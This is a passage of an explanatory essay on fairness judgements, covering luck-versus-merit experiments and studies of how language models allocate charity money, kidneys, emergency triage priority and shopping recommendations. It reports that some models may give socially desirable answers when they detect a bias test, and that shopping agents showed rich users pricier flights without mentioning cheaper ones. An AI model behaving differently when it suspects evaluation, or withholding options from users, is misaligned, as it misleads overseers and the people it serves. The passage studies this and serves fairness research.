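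Smith can't help his metabolism, but people can often influence how badly off they are or how much they produce. For such cases, the economist James Konow proposed an accountability principle, under which a fair share is proportional only to the part of a person's contribution that they control.

Suppose Ana packs 30 boxes and Ben packs 20. A coin toss sets the pay at $3.00 a box for Ana and $1.50 for Ben, so Ana earns $90 and Ben earns $30. If each controls how many boxes they pack but not the pay per box, the principle divides the $120 30 to 20, giving Ana $72 and Ben $48. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Konow had students in Los Angeles divide earnings between two other people who had done real work. The students mostly divided the money in proportion to performance.

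Not everybody reasons this way. In an experiment published in 2007, Alexander Cappelen and other economists in Norway had students choose how much to invest, at a rate of return that the students could not influence. Pairs of students saw each other's investments and returns, and each proposed a division of the total. The researchers looked for three views of fairness, which Ana and Ben's $120 can illustrate:

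- Egalitarians accept neither inequality from choices nor inequality from luck, so they give $60 each.
- Meritocrats accept inequality from choices but not from luck, so they give Ana $72 and Ben $48.
- Libertarians accept both, so they leave Ana with $90 and Ben with $30.

In symbols, if person *i* produces *a*ᵢ at a price *p*ᵢ and the two people's earnings add up to *X*, the fair shares for person *i* are *X*/2, *X* × *a*ᵢ/(*a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ) and *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ respectively. Each view had substantial support among the students. Because the students were dividing their own money, the researchers had to separate fairness from self-interest statistically. Later experiments avoided this problem by having outsiders divide the money.

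### Six dollars between two workers

In the best-known of these, *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden compared Americans with Norwegians. They hired 1,334 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to do three short tasks each. For each task they paired the workers at random and assigned $6 to one member of the pair and nothing to the other. They then asked 1,000 members of the public from each country to act as spectators. Each spectator decided the final pay of one real pair and had no stake in the result.

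Chance determined which of three conditions a spectator was in:

- Luck: a lottery had picked the worker who got the $6. The spectator could move any whole number of dollars to the other worker.
- Merit: the $6 had gone to the more productive worker. Moving money was again free.
- Costly transfer: a lottery had picked the winner, but every dollar the loser received cost the winner two. The options were ($6, $0), ($4, $1), ($2, $2) and ($0, $3).

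The workers did not know in advance how much the tasks would pay. The spectators knew nothing about the workers' nationality, and they knew that the workers would never learn who had first been assigned the $6.

The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure how much inequality each spectator left. For two people, it is the difference between their incomes divided by the total, so it is 1 for ($6, $0), about 0.67 for ($5, $1) and 0 for ($3, $3).

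| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Average Gini, all conditions | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Spectators who equalised pay: luck | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Spectators who equalised pay: merit | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Spectators who equalised pay: costly transfer | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| Rise in Gini when merit replaces luck | 0.195 | 0.152 |
| Rise in Gini when transfers become costly | 0.011 | 0.049 |

In both countries, far fewer spectators equalised pay when merit determined it. Making transfers costly had little effect, even though equalising then destroyed $2 of the $6. The Gini rose in both countries, but neither rise was statistically significant at the 5% level. The source of the inequality mattered to people across the political spectrum, including conservatives, who accepted more inequality than others in both countries.

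The researchers interpret the cost result with a simple model. Let *y* be the share that goes to the worker who started with nothing, *m* the share the spectator thinks fair, *c* the cost of transfers and β the weight on fairness relative to efficiency. The spectator's best choice is

*y* = *m* − *c*/β.

If a large cost *c* barely lowers the amount given, *y*, then the weight on fairness, β, must be large. This doesn't hold for libertarians, who think the fair amount to give, *m*, is zero and so give nothing at any cost. A country with many libertarians can therefore appear indifferent to efficiency. The options were also too coarse for a spectator to lower a 50% share to 40% because of the cost. The experiment is good evidence that fairness mattered more than waste to these spectators, but weaker evidence that waste hardly mattered.

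The same data give estimates of how common each view of fairness is. Egalitarians, who split equally even under merit, made up an estimated 15.3% of spectators in the United States and 35.6% in Norway. Libertarians, who left everything with the lottery winner, made up 29.4% and 13.8%. The share of meritocrats, 37.5% and 42.5%, is the share who favoured the winner under merit minus the share who favoured the winner under luck. The two countries therefore differ mainly in their shares of egalitarians and libertarians. Each spectator made only one choice, so these estimates describe populations and don't show any individual treating luck and merit differently.

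The experiment is also limited evidence about effort, because spectators learned who had been more productive, but not by how much or whether the reason was effort or talent. Under Konow's principle, a worker who was more productive only because they were born quicker would have a weaker claim to the whole $6.

### Sixty countries

The team, joined by a fourth economist, Erik Sørensen, took the experiment to 60 countries through the Gallup World Poll in 2018. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, the study's 65,000 participants came from countries with 80% of the world's population. The three conditions were the same, but the spectators had fewer options. They could leave the pay at ($6, $0), change it to ($4.50, $1.50) or equalise it at ($3, $3). When transfers were costly, the last two became ($3.60, $1.20)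 and ($2, $2). The researchers adjusted the sums for each country's prices. The three options have Ginis of 1, 0.5 and 0 in every condition.

In *Fairness Across the World*, a draft presentation of their results, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) estimated that the Gini rose by 0.259 when merit instead of luck decided the winner. This is equivalent to about half of all spectators moving one option closer to leaving the $6 with the winner. Making transfers costly raised the Gini by 0.050, equivalent to one in ten spectators doing so. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports average Ginis from a later version of the paper: 0.366 for luck, 0.678 for merit and 0.417 for costly transfers. These averages imply that merit had a larger effect than in the draft, 0.312, and that cost had almost the same small effect.

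Countries disagreed most about luck. Spectators in Norway, Canada and the Netherlands left the least inequality when a lottery had caused it, and those in China, Vietnam and India left the most. Merit had the largest effect on how much inequality spectators accepted in Canada, Australia and Portugal. It had the smallest effect in India and China, where they accepted a great deal of inequality even when it was due to luck. AlphaGalileo reports that most people in those two countries opposed redistributing gains made by chance. Merit also had a small effect in Bangladesh, but there it was because spectators accepted less inequality based on performance than those in any other country.

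*Meritocracy as a WEIRD Phenomenon*, which analyses international surveys, finds that a preference for meritocracy is particular to rich Western democracies, and in a narrower sense to English-speaking and Protestant European ones.

The Chinese answers are harder to interpret. *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?* (Belguise, Huang and Mo, 2024) suggests that Chinese participants may be reluctant to make an active choice. The experiment counts anyone who leaves a lottery winner with the $6 as a libertarian, including a person who would rather not interfere with strangers' pay. Bertil Tungodden, one of the experiment's authors, also cautions in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that in some cultures there is no such thing as luck, because everything that happens has a meaning. He describes a follow-up study in which adults divided rewards between children.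 Chinese adults accepted almost as much luck-based inequality between five-year-olds as between adults, while Norwegians accepted roughly none.

People who share a view of fairness can still disagree about what to do because they disagree about the facts. A meritocrat who thinks the rich mostly worked for their money will oppose a tax that one who credits luck would support. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people worldwide think luck matters more than merit in explaining why some are richer than others, but opinions vary. The 2020 draft found no correlation between people's beliefs about the causes of inequality and their choices as spectators, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

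### Who seems to deserve help

People use a wider set of criteria to judge who should get welfare or charity than to divide earnings from a task. The sociologist Wim van Oorschot identified five in *Who Should Get What, and Why?* (2000), and researchers now call them CARIN, after their initials. Some researchers have since compared language models' answers with these criteria.

- Control: people are more willing to help claimants who are not to blame for their need.
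- Attitude: they prefer claimants who are grateful and compliant.
- Reciprocity: they prefer claimants who have contributed in the past or may do so later.
- Identity: they prefer claimants who seem close to themselves, for example in nationality or ethnicity.
- Need: they prefer claimants who are worse off.

CARIN describes five criteria that influence people, without claiming that all five should. Need is the easiest to defend, at least when the purpose is to relieve hardship. People disagree about control, which in Grace's case means whether her gambling weakens her claim to help with her rent. In *Value in equality* (2025), a brief from the International Panel on Social Progress, the effort of the poor most strongly influenced how much redistribution both rich and poor respondents wanted.

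Whether an allocation should reward past contributions depends on its purpose. Such reciprocity suits a pension scheme that people pay into, but in a hardship fund it would penalise someone who could never contribute because a disability has always kept them out of work.

Attitude is a suspect basis for deciding who gets help, because Grace's gratitude changes neither what she owes nor what the money will do for her. Judging people by attitude also rewards those who know how to please an official, and someone facing eviction may not feel like being charming. Attitude matters only in the narrow case where it affects what the help will achieve, as when a patient refuses to take the drug on offer.

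Identity is the most suspect of the five because it conflicts with anonymity, the condition that people's claims should not depend on who they are. It also has large effects. Van Oorschot's *Making the Difference in Social Europe* (2006) found that people across Europe considered the elderly most deserving, followed by the sick and disabled, the unemployed, and finally immigrants. The same IPSP brief reports that racial antagonism matters where rich ethnic majorities restrict redistribution. Cappelen, Falch and Tungodden (2019) asked more than 3,000 Americans to divide earnings between a winner and a loser, and randomly made the loser a man or a woman. Participants gave less to losing men than to losing women.

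*Fair or Unfair?*, from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), reports that people accept luck-based inequality more readily between adults than between children. Children are less responsible for their choices, but that can't explain the difference, because nobody of any age is to blame for losing a lottery. Anyone defending the difference would need another reason, such as a special duty to protect childhood. Belonging to a group can justify a larger share only if there is a reason of this kind.

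### From what people do to what an AI should do

The finding that 82% of people equalise benefits when the numbers describe needs may be evidence that an AI should do so too, but it does not settle the question. Yaari and Bar-Hillel offer a limited defence of drawing such conclusions from people's judgements. They follow Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which one proposes principles, compares them with people's considered judgements and revises whichever seems less secure. Judgements are evidence in this method, so a principle that recommends a division chosen by 2% of respondents needs justification. But the method also allows one, at some point, to keep the principle and reject the judgements.

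People's judgements can contain mistakes that they would regret. Andre (2021) found that Americans who reward hard work mostly did not allow for the circumstances that made it easier or harder to work hard. Some understood that circumstances shape choices, but made no correction because they could not know what a disadvantaged worker would have done under equal conditions. In a related study using short written cases, Andre found that merit judgements can be similarly "shallow" when racism or poverty has shaped the choices. An AI trained to match such judgements would learn to hold people responsible for the effects of discrimination.

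People also make errors about evidence. Suppose a bonus goes to the more productive of two workers half the time and is otherwise decided by a lottery between them. The recipient has a 75% chance of being the more productive worker, because the lottery also picks that worker half the time. A meritocrat needs this figure to decide how much inequality to accept. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden (2022), in *Fairness and limited information*, examined choices of this kind and linked them to irrational updating of beliefs. An AI can follow a meritocrat's idea of fairness and still calculate the probability correctly, and there is no reason to want it to copy the error.

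Agreement also has to come from a case similar to the one being decided. The $6 in the spectator experiments was pay for a task, and the spectators didn't know whether either worker was poor. The results support letting performance affect a bonus, but not food aid, because the spectators never saw most of the facts that matter there.

With those limits, agreement among people supports a few distinctions. An AI dividing something that people need should respond to how much each claimant needs it, and should not treat a strong taste as a need. An AI dividing pay should usually treat performance differently from the result of a lottery. If a model does the opposite, its developers should be ready to explain why. The evidence is better on the direction of these effects than on their size, as the fall from 82% to 38% in the fruit questions shows.

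People don't share a single standard on luck and blame that an AI could copy, and an average of their answers is no substitute. In the American and Norwegian experiment, spectators gave the worker who started with nothing 34% of the money on average, but 52.8% of them split the money equally and 23.6% gave that worker nothing. An AI that always gave 34% would match fewer than a quarter of the spectators. Reproducing the whole spread of answers is worse, because two people with identical claims would get different amounts by chance. An AI that copied the American spectators would give a lottery loser half the money in about 54% of conversations and nothing in about 29%.

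The AI could instead follow the majority, but someone would have to choose which country's majority. Most Norwegians would split a lottery winner's $6, while most people in China would apparently let the winner keep it. If the two workers live in different countries and the asker in a third, the experiments don't establish which public should decide. The person or body with authority over the money has to choose the rule, though they can use surveys to estimate how many people are likely to find it unfair.

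## How language models weigh need and blame

When a language model divides money or ranks patients, its choices reflect some position on whether people who caused their own need should get less help, even if nobody chose it.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) measured how 14 models respond to blame, race and gender when they distribute charity. Earlier studies of bias had contradicted each other, sometimes about the same model. In one study, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 favoured women's names when choosing among job candidates, but offered women lower salaries when setting pay for one candidate at a time. Lukk suspected that such contradictions came from how researchers posed the question, so he presented the same appeals to each model in several ways.

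### Five accounts of the same need

Lukk wrote 75 appeals by hand, using about 1.3 million real campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe as a guide. They cover 15 situations involving medical costs, rent or education, with five accounts of how each need arose. In one situation, a tenant without a car has lost most of their shifts at work, owes two months' rent and fears eviction. The five accounts explain the missing car differently:

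- No cause: the tenant has no reliable transport and doesn't say why.
- Outside cause: an accident damaged the car.
- Own choice: the tenant put off having engine trouble checked until the car broke down.
- Stigmatised cause: the tenant got a drink-driving charge and had an accident.
- Stigmatised cause with redemption: the same thing happened, but the tenant takes responsibility and has started counselling.

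The tenant owes the same rent in every version. Each appeal also includes a name that signals race and gender, such as Emily Johnson or Aisha Washington. To separate race from impressions of competence and effort, Lukk picked names that people had rated as sounding about equally competent and hardworking. With four racial groups and two genders, the 75 appeals become 600.

The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among two, four or five claimants. Lukk asked only for numbers and told the models to go by "funding priority" without saying what the fund was for.

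In the open comparisons, the appeals in a prompt were identical except for one feature, such as the name. In the disguised comparisons, each claimant also had a different story. Lukk rotated the stories among the groups over many prompts so that no group's stories were more moving on average.

### The effects of blame and of names

| Difference between claimants | Type of comparison | Average difference in money |
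|---|---|---|
| Outside cause rather than own choice | Open | $469 |
| Own choice rather than stigmatised cause | Open | $691 |
| Stigmatised cause with redemption rather than without | Open | $795 |
| Race | Open | $36 |
| Race | Disguised | $121 |
| Gender | Open | $25 |
| Gender | Disguised | $102 |

The comparisons of blame had five claimants, so an equal split would have given each $2,000. Claimants with an outside cause received $1,160 more on average than those with a stigmatised cause and no redemption. The reward for redemption is less certain than the other two effects because one model, Grok 4.20, gave a bonus of $3,508, while the other 13 averaged about $590.

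Blame had less effect in disguised comparisons. On a subset of these, the median model gave $165 more for an outside cause than for the claimant's own choice, and $100 more for redemption. These medians aren't directly comparable with the averages in the table, but they suggest that the effects of blame and race are closer in size when both are harder to spot. Showing the five accounts side by side probably draws attention to blame, while showing four otherwise identical people side by side seems to make models avoid any difference by race.

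People disagree about whether someone who is to blame for their need should get less help, for the same reasons as with Grace, the tenant who gambled away her rent. The appeals for rent money describe equal debts, and Lukk gave the models no policy on responsibility. A model that gives less to the tenant who put off a repair is therefore applying one side of this disagreement without disclosing it to the asker.

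The models also kept taking that side when it was harder to defend. On the same subset, Lukk told the models in one version to consider who would benefit most from the money. The median gap between an outside cause and the claimant's own choice rose from $165 to $280. Yet a month's rent keeps a tenant housed whether an accident or a neglected engine caused the shortfall. (When he told them to consider who was most deserving, the gap rose to $381, which is easier to understand.)

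Lukk scored each model on how closely it followed the human pattern of giving less to people who seem to blame for their need (the "control" criterion in CARIN). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored lowest. He warns against treating a high score as a sign of fairness, since it measures agreement with how people tend to judge. He is particularly concerned that models copy people in punishing stigmatised needs. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have penalised these claimants by similar amounts.

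The study contains less evidence about need. Lukk never asked a model to compare a medical request with a rent request, and meant the competing appeals within a category to be similarly serious.

### Equal splits when only the names differ

When only the claimants' names differed, most models split the money equally almost every time. The median model did so in 100% of open comparisons by race and by gender. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, splitting it equally in about a third of the comparisons by race. When only blame differed, the median model split the money equally 3% of the time.

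When Lukk asked models to rank such claimants, some even gave everyone the same rank, although this broke the required format. These ties made up 6.8% of answers in open comparisons by race, but only 0.06% in disguised ones.

An equal split is the right response to claimants who differ only in name, because a name changes nothing in the four-part test. Lukk gives three possible explanations for it:

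- The models detect that somebody is testing them for bias and give the socially desirable answer.
- The models don't infer any purpose, but the prompt resembles bias tests in their training data and brings out the answer they learned there.
- The models treat the claimants equally because that is correct when the only difference is irrelevant to need.

The third explanation is the most charitable, but Lukk points out that the principle should hold whether or not the comparison is obvious. He thinks telling the three apart would require a model whose whole training process is public. He concludes that, under any of them, open comparisons understate the racial and gender gaps in more realistic requests.

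In disguised comparisons by race, equal splits fell to 2%. The claimants now had different stories, which could justify giving them different amounts, so the drop is not in itself evidence of bias. Because the stories balance out, bias would appear as a difference between the groups' averages. That difference was $121 by race, or about 5% of an equal share of $2,500.

Any real gap of this kind is inappropriate, but $121 may overstate it. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favoured, so chance differences raise the average instead of cancelling out. Chance differences tend to be larger when the amounts vary a lot, as they do in disguised comparisons.

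The direction of the bias also depended on the task. When the models rated one appeal at a time, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants on the five-point scale, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When they ranked several appeals together, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind white claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places behind, though that gap could be due to chance, and the rankings showed no clear effect for Black claimants.

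These effects are tiny, but they are inappropriate in any form. They also help explain why earlier studies disagreed. The models always rated appeals one at a time and ranked them in groups, so it is unclear whether the effects reverse direction because of the question (rate or rank) or because of the presence of competing appeals.

### Choosing between kidney patients

A single kidney cannot be split equally. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had nine models from 2024 and 2025 choose which of two patients should receive one, using questions that other researchers had already asked people.

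The first 14 questions described patients by age, number of dependents and daily drinks before diagnosis. When only age or drinking differed, the models mostly chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. People also favoured the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent.

The models differed more from people when the patients' advantages conflicted. In a second experiment, 289 people compared eight patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one alcoholic drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem or a skin cancer in remission). People generally put age first, while many of the models put drinking first.

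Some models chose between patients by a single feature, regardless of the others. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. This resembles a lexicographic ordering, in which a second feature matters only when the patients are tied on the first. People were more flexible, and some chose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

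People disagree about whether age and dependents should count at all. Letting one feature override everything else is harder to defend, because drinking slightly less could then outweigh a large difference in health. The experiment doesn't show that the models would go that far, because it included only two widely separated levels of drinking.

A third set of questions used cases on which people are known to disagree. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they would work after the transplant, and less weight to time on the waiting list and to obesity. A patient's children or lighter drinking also did less to offset a record of serious crimes in the models' choices than in people's.

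Using years of life gained is appropriate if the purpose is to get the most benefit from each kidney. Using a criminal record is much more doubtful, because a conviction is a poor predictor of how well a transplant will work.

#### Indecision

Dickerson and colleagues also let the models choose to flip a coin. People used this option across most of the questions, but the models rarely did. The models also rarely chose "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" when the researchers offered one of these instead. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip more often than the other models, but still much less often than people.

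The models also gave more uniform answers than people did when they had to choose. People picked the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. Uniform answers treat identical patients alike, but a doctor who sees one confident answer may not realise that many people would choose the other patient. A model could avoid this by giving a consistent answer and adding that the choice is disputed.

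#### Fine-tuning on people's choices

The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) four smaller models on choices between kidney patients. 132 people had each made 40 of these choices. The models trained on the first 30 from each person, 3,960 in total, and then predicted the last ten.

The best language model, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58% to 77% correct. A decision tree, a much simpler program that learns a flow chart of questions, reached 78% on the same data. The remaining errors may therefore come more from disagreement among the 132 people than from weakness in the language model.

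After fine-tuning, the models also chose lighter drinkers more often and patients with fewer dependents less often, in line with the people's choices. When the training data included coin flips, the models learned to flip coins, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

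So a few thousand examples can substantially change how a model ranks patients.

#### Swapping the patients

Dickerson and colleagues also checked whether describing Patient B before Patient A changed the models' choices in the original 14 questions.

| Model | Questions on which the preferred patient changed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o | 7% |
| DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 | 14% |
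| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36% |

A model's answer plainly should not depend on which patient comes first. The answers changed only in the seven questions where the patients had different numbers of dependents, the feature on which the models were already least settled. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer in five of those seven questions when the order changed.

### Past conduct as evidence and as blame

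A history of heavy drinking can count against a kidney patient for two reasons. It may be evidence that the transplant will do less good, for example because the patient is likely to keep drinking and become ill again. This is a predictive use of conduct. In a punitive use, the decision-maker thinks the patient deserves the kidney less, however well the transplant would work.

Under a purely predictive rule, a patient's past conduct affects their priority only by changing the estimate of how much they would benefit from the kidney. Under a punitive rule, past conduct still affects priority when that benefit is known and fixed.

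Suppose two patients would each gain ten years of life from a kidney transplant. One damaged his kidneys by drinking, and the other has an inherited disease. A rule that maximises predicted years of life treats them the same. If the drinker would gain only six years, the rule favours the other patient, but it would also favour that patient over someone who would gain only six years because of an inherited heart defect.

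In the four-part test, the predictive use concerns how much people will benefit from the kidney. It is appropriate when benefit is part of the purpose and the evidence is good. The punitive use is contested because it concerns the strength of the patient's claim.

Neither of the studies described so far fully separates judgments about past conduct from predictions about future conduct. A kidney patient's past drinking could suggest future drinking. A tenant who has started counselling may be more likely to keep a job and pay next month's rent, so the reward for redemption in Lukk's study could be partly predictive. A predictive reason for giving less to the tenant who put off a car repair is harder to find, unless the models treated the delay as a sign that the tenant would waste the money.

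#### What models do when the benefit is equal

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, came closer to isolating blame. They described two patients who needed the same kidney and differed only in that Patient B had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. B had since stopped, and the description equalised the medical effects of the behaviour. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning (where the model works through a problem before it answers), making 19 configurations.

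The models agreed with people that patients are responsible for harmful behaviour. In a related set of cases, people rated this responsibility 4.42 out of 5 on average, and the models rated it 4.43. But the two groups allocated the kidney very differently.

| | Chose Patient A, who had no such history |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

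Most models chose to decide at random instead. They also rated it unfair to decide based on B's behaviour, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people. Hosseini and colleagues read the written reasoning of models that held B highly responsible but still chose to decide at random. In most of it, the models acknowledged B's responsibility but gave priority to fairness or equal treatment.

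There were exceptions in both directions. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A, while GPT-5.4 mini chose B about 20% of the time, which is hard to justify on any view.

When patients would benefit equally, most models did not penalize them for past conduct. Many doctors and philosophers would approve, but most of the human participants would not. Whichever view is right, a model might mislead a doctor if it agrees that the patient is responsible but doesn't take that into account in its recommendation.

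The result seems to conflict with the earlier kidney study, in which models almost never flipped a coin. To check whether the wording was the cause, Hosseini and colleagues offered "flip a coin" as the random option, and the models still chose it. Their explanation is that the patients in the earlier study differed in ways the models were willing to use, while those in the new study differed only in a feature the models refused to act on.

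There is a similar tension with Lukk's finding that models give less money to people who seem to be at fault. Several differences between the studies could explain it. Lukk's appeals left room for predictive reasons, he didn't offer a random choice, and he turned off or limited extended reasoning where he could. Hosseini and colleagues found that models without extended reasoning were more likely to favour the blameless patient. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time, so it is too early to say whether models are generally forgiving or harsh.

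#### Ignorance of the risk

Hosseini and colleagues also varied whether Patient B could have known that the behaviour was dangerous. People's answers hardly changed. The models held B much less responsible when B had no access to the information. In that case, models without extended reasoning chose Patient A 12.6% of the time, compared with 37.4% when B knew the risk. They were about as lenient when a person or an AI had wrongly told B that the behaviour was safe.

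This sensitivity is appropriate if blame should count, since people are less to blame for a risk they couldn't have known about. If blame shouldn't count, neither B's drinking nor B's knowledge of the risk is relevant. Hosseini and colleagues add that accurate health information is unequally available, so the models' leniency would tend to favour patients from less informed communities.

#### A reason to expect less benefit

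The researchers repeated the test with lung cancer treatment and hip replacements, using smoking as the behaviour. The hip patients' smoking hadn't caused their arthritis, but it made recovery from surgery harder. There was therefore a reason to favour the non-smoker based on likely outcomes, but much less reason to blame the smoker.

Models favoured the non-smoker in 23% of hip cases, compared with 16% for kidneys and 12% for lung cancer. The difference was not statistically significant and came mostly from a few models. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning chose at random in every kidney and lung case but favoured the non-smoker in 85% of hip cases. We would expect this pattern from a model that uses conduct to predict benefit but not to assign blame. Most of the other models chose at random in all three settings, which suggests that they may ignore conduct even when it affects how well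 a treatment will work.

### Labels in patients' records

In an emergency department, the most important prediction is which patient will get worse without prompt care. In a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center compared models' priorities with what later happened to real patients. They used records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to pair patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026). Three open-source models then predicted which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and chose which should be prioritized.

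With only neutral clinical information, the models did well above chance. The researchers then added one detail to the record of the patient who had actually deteriorated, testing 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing that patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the model's choice away from them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor label caused harmful changes in every model and at both hospitals.

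These changes are errors whatever one's view of blame, because the patient who lost priority was the one who became seriously ill. But the details may still be useful evidence. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients with the same symptoms, even a well-calibrated model would rank them lower and be wrong about the minority who deteriorate. The researchers added the labels to patients already known to have deteriorated, so any downward adjustment would count as a mistake. Testing whether the adjustment is justified on average would require comparing how often real frequent visitors and other patients deteriorate.

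The effect of wording is more clearly a fault. Alexander reports that stigmatising phrases did more harm than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. If two phrases convey the same facts, a patient's priority shouldn't depend on which one the nurse wrote. Some of the pairs differed in substance, though. One compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which describes a patient in a different condition. Even so, injecting heroin on the day of the visit is arguably a reason to see someone sooner, so it can't easily justify a lower priority.

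Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, found that stigmatising language in clinical notes skews models' decisions, and they point out that clinicians often use it unintentionally. Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, found that a referral's framing can change a model's triage decision. A hospital that wants fair triage from a model must therefore pay attention to what its staff write in the records.

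#### When a group is used as evidence

Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful changes in the emergency study, but gender had a very large effect in another study. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same symptoms (persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances) and varied only the patient's age and gender.

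| Model | Young women sent to the emergency room | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The difference disappeared at age 65. The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure in the skull and is more common in women of childbearing age. For men, they still considered a growth in the brain possible. They rated the symptoms as similarly severe for both.

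The models used gender as a predictor, and the statistical link behind their diagnosis is real. Their sensitivity to gender is still inappropriate, because a more likely diagnosis doesn't rule out a more dangerous one. Suppose the chance of a growth is 10% for the man and 5% for the woman, and a hospital wants to urgently examine anyone whose chance is above 2%. Both patients should then go to the emergency room. Wong recommends that triage systems assess urgency separately from the most probable diagnosis.

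## When the identity of the asker changes the answer

An AI can learn a lot about its users, who may state their age or job or reveal such details through their name, writing style or connected inbox. In the studies of kidney patients and aid appeals, the models judged other people. But when a shopper asks for a flight or an employee asks what salary to request, the identity at issue is the user's own, and the AI is supposed to be on the user's side.

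### Flights for rich and poor users

Priyanshu and colleagues tested whether shopping agents recommend different things to rich and poor users who make the same request. They invented 32 users, all named Alex, one for each combination of five traits with two versions each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Sixteen users are rich and 16 are struggling, and the two groups have the same mix of the other four traits.

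The 13 models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. In most trials, the agent could look up the user's profile or read the user's emails before picking its five options. The researchers measured the gap as

Δ = average price recommended to rich users − average price recommended to poor users.

Everyone faces the same prices, so any gap must come from the options the agent picks. The table shows the gaps for some of the models when they had access to the whole profile.

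| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Unreliable |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to rich users in every category with reliable data. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information recommended flights that cost an average of $85 more for rich users and $51 less for poor ones. For insurance, the differences were $172 more for rich users and $14 less for poor ones, though the $14 difference could be due to chance. One figure is missing because Gemini models sometimes invented catalogue entries.

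Hiding the financial part of the profile almost removed the flight gap, leaving between −$11 and $17 depending on the model. Hiding other traits did not help, and sometimes widened the gap. Hiding users' employment from GPT-5.5 increased its insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month.

Agents could also infer a user's wealth from emails. Each inbox held ten emails, including one about a tax return that mentioned either $847,000 in capital gains or $31,400 in wages. When agents had only the inbox, the flight gap was on average about a third as large as when they had the profile. Limiting how much an agent could read sometimes widened the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of $248 after reading two emails and $59 after reading the whole inbox, perhaps because agents tended to open the financial emails first and the later emails diluted their effect.

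### When the user asks for the cheapest flight

Each gap in the table is an average over four kinds of request: no stated preference, cheapest option, best quality, and a firm limit ("Under $200" for flights).

When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus had the largest gap across all flight requests, so most of that gap must come from requests that didn't mention price.

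The $200 limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The limit itself explains part of the drop, because the cheapest flight in the catalogue cost $91 and an agent that obeys it can't produce a gap above $109. But the gap fell well below that. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest this is because an agent may take "cheapest" to mean cheap for someone with this user's income, while a dollar limit isn't open to interpretation.

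When rich users asked for the cheapest flight, agents rarely told them that they had considered anything besides price. Priyanshu and colleagues don't report how often agents disclosed this, but they say the agents usually offered a more expensive itinerary without mentioning a cheaper one. A user who sees only the shortlist can't tell that a cheaper flight was left out.

### Is this useful personalisation?

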